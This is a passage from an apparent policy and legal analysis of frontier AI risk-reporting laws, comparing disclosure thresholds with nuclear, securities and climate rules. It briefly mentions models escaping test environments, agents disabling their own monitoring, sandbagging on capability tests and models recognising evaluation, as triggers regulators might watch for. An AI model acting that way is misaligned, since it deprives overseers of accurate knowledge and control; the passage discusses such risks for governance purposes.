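But courts can count each misleading communication to the public as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation, under this law and the state's ban on false advertising. OpenAI has far more users than Johnson & Johnson had pelvic mesh customers, so its total penalty could be large even if the penalty per violation is low. It is hard to count a single missing report under SB 53 as many violations.

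The suit suggests that an attorney general with broad general powers may not need a special disclosure statute to punish a dangerous practice after it becomes public. SB 53 adds more before that point, when the attorney general does not yet know there is anything to investigate. The suit does not show that SB 53 has failed, since the law had been in force for less than a year, and Bonta may have used information that developers reported under it or may add claims later.

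According to the Associated Press, at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. Those suits concern consumer protection, not catastrophic risk.

### The White House accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court as a contract with the public.

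A promise can still have legal consequences. If a signatory tells customers that an outside auditor has reviewed its controls when no auditor has, a state can sue it for deception. Investors in a publicly traded signatory could bring a half-truth case if the statement affected the share price. As with a known trend, the company faces less legal risk if it signs the accord and says nothing more about it.

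The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. These include laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that would violate the Constitution.

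An executive order cannot cancel a state statute; Congress must override it, or a court must find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. All three states also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, once the state has designated one. Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

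### Whether a state can compel an opinion about risk

The First Amendment protects companies from government orders to speak as well as from censorship. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts usually apply a stricter test to laws that compel a company to express an opinion, and many of those laws fail it.

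A risk assessment is partly an opinion. The dates of a model's release or of an incident are facts, but a developer's estimate of how likely the model is to help someone make a biological weapon is a judgement on which experts disagree.

California's climate-risk law, SB 261, raises the same problem. It requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue doing business in the state to publish a report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances and what they are doing about it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, arguing that the law forces companies to give subjective views on a controversial subject. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to block it, finding that the state had a substantial interest in giving investors reliable information.

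In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 while it considered the appeal, but declined to suspend a companion law that requires companies to measure and publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The court did not explain why it treated the two laws differently, but a measured quantity is much closer to a plain fact than a judgement about future risk is. The judges heard arguments in January 2026, and California's air regulator said it would not enforce SB 261's original reporting deadline while the suspension lasted.

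Two other Ninth Circuit decisions, both from 2024, are a more direct threat to SB 53. In a case brought by the social media company X, the court blocked a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess, in reports for the state, whether their services could expose children to harmful content. California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the court replied that the state had cited no authority for the idea that confidentiality made the First Amendment irrelevant. Confidentiality may therefore not protect SB 53's internal-use summaries either.

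SB 53 has some advantages over those laws. It concerns the physical danger of a company's own product, whereas those laws concern which speech is hateful or bad for children. It also lets each developer choose its own thresholds and methods, so the developer reports its own view rather than one the state has written for it. This lack of standards makes the law easy to satisfy, but it may also help the law in court. The SEC has long required managers to give their judgement about the future under Item 303, but courts have traditionally given the government more latitude in securities regulation than elsewhere and might not extend it to a state safety law.

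New York and Illinois are in other federal circuits. In 2006 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, struck down a state law requiring shops to put an "18" sticker on video games that the law defined as sexually explicit, because the label conveyed a subjective and controversial message. Illinois could reply that a risk summary, unlike the sticker, expresses the developer's opinion rather than the state's.

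Incident reporting duties are the part of these laws least vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because they mostly require developers to state what happened and when. A developer would probably challenge the forward-looking duties instead. SB 53's provisions are severable, so a court could strike down those duties and leave the rest in force. The state would then still learn of a death caused by a model, but it could no longer require the developer to report its assessment of that danger beforehand.

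## Where to set the reporting threshold for frontier risks

California, New York and Illinois let each developer decide how likely a catastrophe has to be before the developer reports on it. A legislature that wanted to set the threshold itself could choose among several kinds of rule, and a developer could have to report a danger under one rule but not under another.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a model that could help criminals shut down a region's electricity and water. Its risk staff estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people and do $50 billion of damage. The scandal after an attack would cost the developer 30 percent of its value, or $300 billion. Investors' expected loss is therefore $300 million a year, or 0.03 percent of the company's value, and the public's is 10 lives and $50 million a year.

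### Six ways to write the rule

A legislature could write any of the following rules. The figures are examples, except for the 50 deaths and $1 billion, which come from the state laws.

1. Probability floor: report a danger if the chance that it will cause serious harm in the coming year is at least 5 percent.
2. Expected harm: multiply the yearly probability by the harm, and report if the result is at least five deaths or $100 million.
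3. Severity floor with a very low probability floor: report any danger that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, unless its yearly probability is below one in a million.
4. Capability trigger: report when a model can do a named thing in a standard test, such as shutting down a simulated power company's network without human help.
5. Event trigger: report when a named thing happens, such as a model escaping from its test environment or someone stealing its weights.
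6. Qualitative standard: report any danger that is "material".

Item 303's two-step test works roughly like a minimum probability with no stated number, and *Basic* works like an expected-harm rule. The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations instead determines who has to report at all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using such compute thresholds only as an initial filter, because the amount of computing is a very imperfect guide to danger.

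Each rule also depends on which harms count. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people may accept quite different levels of risk depending on whether they measure lives lost or quality of life. All the figures above count deaths and dollars, so none would cover damage to a country's press.

### The same danger under each rule

The table shows whether the developer has to report at its own estimate and at estimates ten times lower and ten times higher. It assumes the model has passed the simulated attack test and no real attack or escape has happened.

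| | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected yearly harm to the public** | 1 death, $5 million | 10 deaths, $50 million | 100 deaths, $500 million |
| **Expected yearly loss to investors** | 0.003% of value | 0.03% of value | 0.3% of value |
| Probability floor | No | No | No |
| Expected harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Severity floor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
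| Event trigger | No | No | No |
| Material to investors | No | Probably not | Arguable |
| Material to the public | Arguable | Probably | Almost certainly |

The tenfold changes affect the result only under the expected-harm rule and the qualitative standard. The probability floor excludes all three versions, even though the highest estimate implies 100 deaths a year. The capability trigger gives the same result for all three because it depends on what the model can do, and the event trigger requires no report until something goes wrong.

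Even if each death counts as a $13 million loss, close to the value US transport regulators have used, the public's expected loss is $180 million a year, less than investors' $300 million. Investors' loss looks immaterial only because the company is so large.

The result would be similar for a smaller company. Shareholders can lose at most what they have invested, so their expected loss from a disaster, as a share of the company's value, cannot exceed the disaster's probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.1 percent. If investors care only about expected losses of at least 1 percent of the company's value a year, no danger with a yearly probability below 1 percent can be material to them, however many people it would kill.

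As with the mining company's dam, the answer also depends on the period, because the chance of at least one attack rises to about 1 percent over ten years. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit companies' business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm could fall outside that period. A rule could avoid this by covering any harm that a decision made this year might eventually cause.

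### What other industries tolerate

Limits on acceptable risk are useful for deciding where to set a reporting threshold. A regulator needs to hear about a danger before it becomes unacceptable, so the reporting threshold should be lower than the limit on acceptable risk.

Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators' limits for accidents that could kill 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators treated 1 in a million as acceptable and 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The blackout would kill ten times as many people, so even the developer's lowest estimate would be unacceptable by the British standard. Yet a probability floor would allow the developer to stay silent, and a rule based on materiality to investors probably would too.

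Companies must reduce risks between the two British limits until the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A regulator can check whether they have done so only if it knows about the risk, which is an argument for setting the reporting threshold near one in a million.

These industries have long records of accidents, and their regulators could compare the benefits of one activity with those of another. When maritime regulators weigh risks against benefits, they estimate the benefits from company revenue, a method that would miss most of the value of, for example, a scientific discovery made with AI. But a reporting rule gives officials the information they would need to decide how much risk is worth accepting, and it does not require anyone to have decided already.

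### How AI developers set their own limits

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger specific mitigation measures. For example, a developer might tighten security once a model can give a novice substantial help with a weapon.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. A model's ability to attack a power company is easier to measure than the chance that somebody will use it to do so, because that chance also depends on who has access and how well the company defends itself. They recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. They also suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a developer to notify its board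 or a regulator.

Developers have been reluctant to attach numbers to the probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a zero on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gave no probability for any particular risk. The blackout would count as severe because of the deaths, although its $50 billion of damage would not be enough on its own.

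*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that developers have filled a gap left by public institutions. Because society has not agreed on how safe is safe enough, developers can adopt unverifiable or speculative thresholds that resemble established safety standards but do not serve the same function. Koessler and colleagues are more sympathetic to developers' own thresholds, but they also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risk.

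A developer can also avoid a threshold by defining the risk narrowly. If it divided the 1-in-1,000 danger into 20 equally likely scenarios, one for each region's grid, each would have a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000 and an expected toll of half a death. None would reach the expected-harm threshold. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains that the EU's rules on digital failures at financial companies go further, by adding together incidents that share a root cause. A rule for AI should do the same for scenarios that depend on the same capability.

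A danger can also go unreported because of the baseline a developer chooses. Many developers report marginal risk, the increase in risk over a baseline, but they use different baselines. If a rival's model already gives criminals the same help, a developer could say its own model adds almost no risk. The rival could say the same, and neither would report the danger. A legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to state the total risk alongside their own contribution.

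### What nuclear operators have to report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, makes extensive use of probabilities, but operators don't have to calculate one before picking up the telephone. The current federal regulation, in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sets deadlines by what has happened:

- one hour after the operator declares an emergency;
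- four hours after the start of a shutdown that the plant's operating limits require;
- eight hours after an event that seriously degrades the plant's main safety barriers, or after discovery of a problem that could have prevented a safety system from working.

eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days of discovery for the events it lists. Some triggers for plants that process nuclear fuel require even less judgement. eCFR's *Reportable Safety Events* requires these plants to report within an hour if a worker takes in at least 30 milligrams of soluble uranium.

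In the NRC's accident precursor programme, staff use the reports to estimate the chance that each event would have led to damage to the reactor's core. If a backup pump was broken for a month, they calculate how much that raised the chance of core damage. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Its goal is to have no significant precursors in any year.

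The blackout's probability equals the NRC's figure for a significant precursor, but the NRC's figure is the chance of core damage given one event, and a damaged core may harm nobody if the containment building holds. The developer's figure for the blackout is the yearly chance of 10,000 deaths, and the NRC would be alarmed by a much smaller chance of that many deaths.

This division of labour suits a regulator that works alone. The operator reports facts that an inspector can check, and a single team estimates the probabilities consistently. The operator has less opportunity to keep an event out of the system by underestimating its importance.

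The NRC could write its list of triggers because engineers know a lot about how reactors fail. For example, core damage is a well-defined step between a broken pump and a release of radiation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor or aircraft fails, but general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. The NRC also requires operators to report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood" during an event, and a similar duty might help with unlisted AI failures. It could cover an agent that disabled its monitoring for reasons its developer couldn't explain, even if no listed trigger applied.

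In AI, near misses are the closest equivalent to precursors. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied incident reports to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the state later adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition is better because its deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. Aviation authorities investigate near misses under a no-blame principle. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes explicit coverage of near misses among its tests of a country's reporting system.

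### When estimates differ a hundredfold

The obvious objection to any rule that uses a probability is that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose one criminal group attempts the blackout each year and has to succeed at five independent steps, such as breaking into the network and avoiding detection. If its chance of succeeding at each step is 25 percent, its chance of completing the attack is about 1 in 1,000. At 16 percent per step, that chance is about 1 in 10,000, and at 40 percent it is about 1 in 100. Experts who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach estimates that differ a hundredfold.

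The steps are probably not independent either. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at creating malware is also likely to be good at avoiding detection. In the extreme case where the group either succeeds at every step or fails at every step, a 25 percent chance at each step means a 25 percent chance of a blackout. Most current risk models still assume independence. To account for dependence, an analyst would have to estimate ten pairwise correlations for five steps and 45 for ten steps.

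Nobody can check the answer either. Analysts can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes have not occurred and developers document near misses poorly. The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on did not resolve this problem, but several possible replies make it less damaging to a reporting rule.

The rule could require a range rather than a single number, and apply the threshold to the top of the range. If the developer's analysts put the chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, they would estimate an expected toll of 1 to 100 deaths, and a report would be due if 100 deaths met the threshold. The workshop's participants thought thresholds should be set using upper estimates, because a risk model usually covers only some of the possible scenarios and so tends to give a lower bound.

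A developer could still narrow its range or understate its figures. If its analysts lowered their estimate for every step from 25 to 16 percent, the expected toll would fall from ten deaths to one, below the reporting threshold, and no single change would look outrageous. Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring diverse outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to influence the total.

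The legislature could also make the difficult estimate once, when it writes the rule, and use it to choose capability triggers. Developers would then report test results instead of probabilities. If the estimate was poor, the regulator would receive too many reports or too few, but it could correct the trigger for everyone.

Finally, a developer could be required to report a danger even if it doesn't know how likely the danger is. The very low probability floor could work like the second step of Item 303's test, so that a developer would have to report a sufficiently severe danger unless it could show that the yearly chance was below one in a million. Developers could rarely show that for a new kind of model, so the duty to report would depend almost entirely on severity.

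Some evidence suggests that figures like 1 in 1,000 are plausible. The experts whose views Saeri and colleagues used gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, between 2025 and 2030. If one of those risks has a 10 percent chance over six years, and ten developers contribute equally to it, each accounts for a yearly chance of about 1 in 600. These are opinions about the whole industry under business as usual, and they may be badly wrong. They also illustrate a flaw in applying a probability floor to each company separately, since a danger that is quite likely overall may be improbable at every single developer.

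### Too many reports

A low threshold might produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court raised the same concern about shareholders, but a regulator can hire people to sort reports, which most shareholders can't.

NRC figures in a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, show how much sorting this takes. Between 1969 and 2005, the precursor programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions. Of these, 262 (0.42 percent) exceeded a one-in-a-million probability of core damage, and 26 exceeded 1 in 1,000. Three exceeded 1 in 10, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. On average, staff reviewed about 1,700 items a year to find seven precursors.

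The regulator found the seven because it had the other 1,693 to look through, and it didn't have to treat them all as urgent. The NRC wants an immediate report when it may have to act at once or needs accurate information to answer public concern, and it accepts a later written report for anything else. A frontier developer could likewise report an escaped agent within hours and include the 1-in-1,000 blackout risk in a quarterly summary.

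Regulators can also change a threshold later. In 2000 the NRC amended its rules to reduce reports of events of little or no safety significance. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned it to abolish immediate notification for non-emergency events. In 2021 the NRC agreed to consider the petition's issues in its rulemaking, but the four-hour and eight-hour reporting duties were still in the regulations in July 2026. A threshold that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high, because the regulator can see which reports it doesn't need but can't see the events that go unreported.

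The number of AI reports would probably be manageable. Ten developers each reporting ten dangers a quarter would file 400 reports a year, less than a quarter of the NRC's load. But the NRC had engineers who could analyse its reports, and the state offices would have to recruit people who could do the same for AI. Without them, a low threshold would produce reports that no one in those offices could analyse.

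### Reports that help attackers

A report on the blackout might explain which step criminals find hardest and how much the model helps with it. Publishing it in full would help criminals and might also expose the developer's trade secrets or the weak points in its monitoring.

Tiered disclosure deals with most of this. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues favoured sharing the broader findings widely and giving detailed scenarios and figures only to trusted technical bodies. In the blackout case, the public might learn that the developer had reported a severe cyber danger and whether the developer had reduced it. The regulator would see the range of probabilities and the reasoning behind it, and only a few officials responsible for protecting power networks would see the steps of the attack.

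Developers already share some sensitive material this way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, existing internal documents and answered its questions for a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. The paper suggests that public disclosures could be high-level summaries of how a developer uses its models.

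Secrecy has drawbacks when only one body enforces the duty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews by outsiders working inside a developer, notes that if nothing about a review becomes public, nobody outside can judge its quality and the developer faces no public pressure to act on it. Confirming only that a review took place gives limited reassurance. For reports of severe dangers, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the details secret until the developer has fixed the problem, as security researchers do with software flaws, and then publish them unless they would still help an attacker.

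### The reward for not looking

If a company must report the risks it knows about, it has a reason to learn less about them. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyse this incentive in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, using a model where companies can pay to find out how much harm their products will do.

If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good news and withholds bad news. Buyers are suspicious of silence, but they don't assume the worst, because a silent company may not have investigated. If disclosure is compulsory, the company has to publish the bad news too, so investigating is worth less to it and fewer companies pay to do so. Compulsory disclosure therefore lets society get more out of what companies know, but companies know less, so either rule can be better overall.

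The developer might face the same calculation. Suppose a thorough test of its model costs $5 million and finding ordinary flaws early is worth $15 million. The test also has a 10 percent chance of revealing a reportable danger, and reporting it would delay the model's release at a cost of $200 million.

value of testing without a duty to report = 15 − 5 = $10 million

value of testing with a duty to report = 15 − 5 − (0.1 × 200) = −$10 million

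The developer tests in the first case but not in the second, so a duty meant to reveal the danger leaves everyone, including the developer, unaware of it.

Polinsky and Shavell's model gives less reason to prefer voluntary disclosure for catastrophes than for ordinary products. In the model, letting companies stay silent can be better for society because they discover and publish more good news, which helps buyers choose. That doesn't help the people who would die in a blackout, because they aren't choosing a product. In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell concluded that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers, though buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. But developers would still have an incentive not to test, which is a problem because they can't fix dangers they haven't found.

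The natural remedy is a duty to assess risks. Polinsky and Shavell note that the harmful effect of compulsory disclosure would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. In practice, regulators know too little to do that. American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is toxic. A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps, and new models would make it outdated much faster. Regulators would need to revise the list often and add a general duty to investigate any serious warning sign that the tests did not cover.

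In the example, the developer would skip the test unless the expected penalty exceeded $10 million, which is ten times California's maximum for one violation. The regulator could easily detect the breach, however, because it would be expecting a document that never arrived.

A developer might instead run the test but not write down the result. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that unless the law requires documentation, companies have a perverse incentive to suppress it. Lawyers advise clients to be careful about what they put in writing, and plaintiffs have won cases with internal documents, as in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which concerned the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes companies burying investigators' findings after cyberattacks to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A duty to assess therefore has to include a duty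 to record the assessment and keep it.

#### Protecting honest estimates

Even a developer that has done the test may fear that its estimate will become the main evidence against it in a lawsuit. It could estimate the risk of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and release the model with added safeguards, and the attack might still happen. The workshop participants proposed a safe harbor for people who disclose a danger in good faith before they have a remedy. They also wanted a neutral third party to receive reports, like the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to send safety data directly to their regulator.

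If such protection covered suits over the blackout itself, the developer could file a few pages and release a dangerous model with less care. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification. If the safe harbor kept the estimate out of court, victims could not use the kind of internal document that exposed DuPont and General Motors.

A narrower safe harbor would protect a developer from a penalty for a wrong estimate if it used a reasonable method, recorded its assumptions and reported on time. It would not protect a developer that ignored its own analysts, and victims could still use the documents in a suit over the harm. Some developers would still worry about those suits, but a compulsory, recorded assessment would make it harder for them to respond by staying ignorant of the risks.

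### When only one body polices the threshold

A reporting threshold based on a model's capabilities is easier to enforce than one based on the probability of harm. If the threshold is success in a simulated attack, the regulator can rerun the attack and see whether the model succeeds. To challenge a risk estimate of 1 in 10,000, the regulator may have to redo the whole analysis. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that checking compliance with risk thresholds takes considerable effort and expertise.

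Suppose a regulator has $2 million a year to check 40 reports from ten developers. Under the capability trigger, checking a report means rerunning a test. If that costs $50,000, the regulator can check all 40. Under the probability rule, it means reviewing a probability estimate. If that costs $500,000, the regulator can check four. If a breach carries a $1 million penalty and every check catches any breach, the expected sanction is $1 million under the capability trigger and $100,000 under the probability rule. The difference comes entirely from the cost of checking, because when only the regulator can enforce the duty, its budget limits how many reports are checked.

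A qualitative standard such as "material catastrophic risk" may also stay vague for decades if only an attorney general can sue and she brings one case every few years. *TSC*, *Basic* and *Matrixx*, which gave "material" much of its present meaning, all began as private suits, and companies learned a little more from each about what they had to disclose. With so few cases, developers would interpret the standard for themselves, mostly in their own favour.

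Checkable triggers are easier to game, however. If the rule requires a report when a model completes all ten stages of the simulated attack, a developer need not report a model that completes nine. It might stop testing there, or train the model to do worse on that test while leaving it able to do much the same thing on a real network. Workshop participants also worried about models that recognise when someone is evaluating them. The regulator can limit these problems by keeping some tests secret, changing them often, and setting the trigger well below the capability it fears, perhaps at six stages instead of ten. A judgement standard has no exact threshold for a developer to stay just below, though the developer can argue about what the standard means.

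The nuclear rules combine both kinds of trigger. A required shutdown is easy to verify, while the "seriously degraded" standard lets the NRC object if an operator fails to report a problem the list doesn't cover. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar combination in the industry's safety analysis, which uses a bounded set of fixed accident scenarios alongside comprehensive probability estimates. An AI regulator could routinely check the capability and event triggers and save its expensive investigations for a few suspected breaches of a general duty to report severe dangers.

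That general duty would still depend on tips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that other reporting systems often require reports from companies and allow them from users or the public. Under such a system, customers, outside researchers and employees could add information even if none of them could sue. The regulator could compare their reports with the developer's, as NHTSA could have compared Honda's reports with court files.

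### One threshold or two

A single threshold for investors and the public would serve at least one of them badly. If the developer had to report only when the expected loss reached 1 percent of its value, it would not have to report the blackout risk until the yearly probability rose to about 1 in 30, when the public would face an expected toll of more than 300 deaths a year. If every listed company instead had to tell investors about any one-in-a-million disaster, annual reports would grow even longer and investors would learn little from most of the additions.

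With two thresholds, the developer would still make disclosures to investors under Items 303 and 105, and would also send the regulator a safety report under a severity floor with fixed triggers. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, only the safety report would be required, although the developer might still mention cyberattacks in its risk factors. The duty to report to the regulator could also apply to private companies, which have no public investors to warn.

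Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects, and he thinks its disclosures describe effort rather than results. The new statement would cover who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. That would bring in everyday harms, such as workers losing skills, that a threshold of 50 deaths excludes. The proposal sets no probability or harm threshold, though, so a company could fill the statement with the same general warnings it gives investors.

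A standard list would make such a statement harder to pad. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a common set of AI risks, plus those matched to their industry and their role in developing or using AI. A developer of general-purpose models would then have to address misalignment, which few companies in their sample acknowledged. They also cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers after the law required them to disclose emissions in their annual reports. But emissions, like mine-safety citations, are easier to check than a company's own estimates of future harm.

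The two duties would affect each other. If the regulator reacted to the safety report by restricting the model, the developer might have to disclose the lost sales as a known trend under Item 303. If the developer assured investors that its models were safe while telling the regulator about a 1-in-1,000 chance of mass death, investors who learned of the report could allege that those assurances were half-truths.

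Two thresholds also give officials two sets of documents to compare. If the SEC and the safety regulator could see each other's files, they could ask why a company had warned one audience and reassured the other. Without that access, only the company would have both reports.
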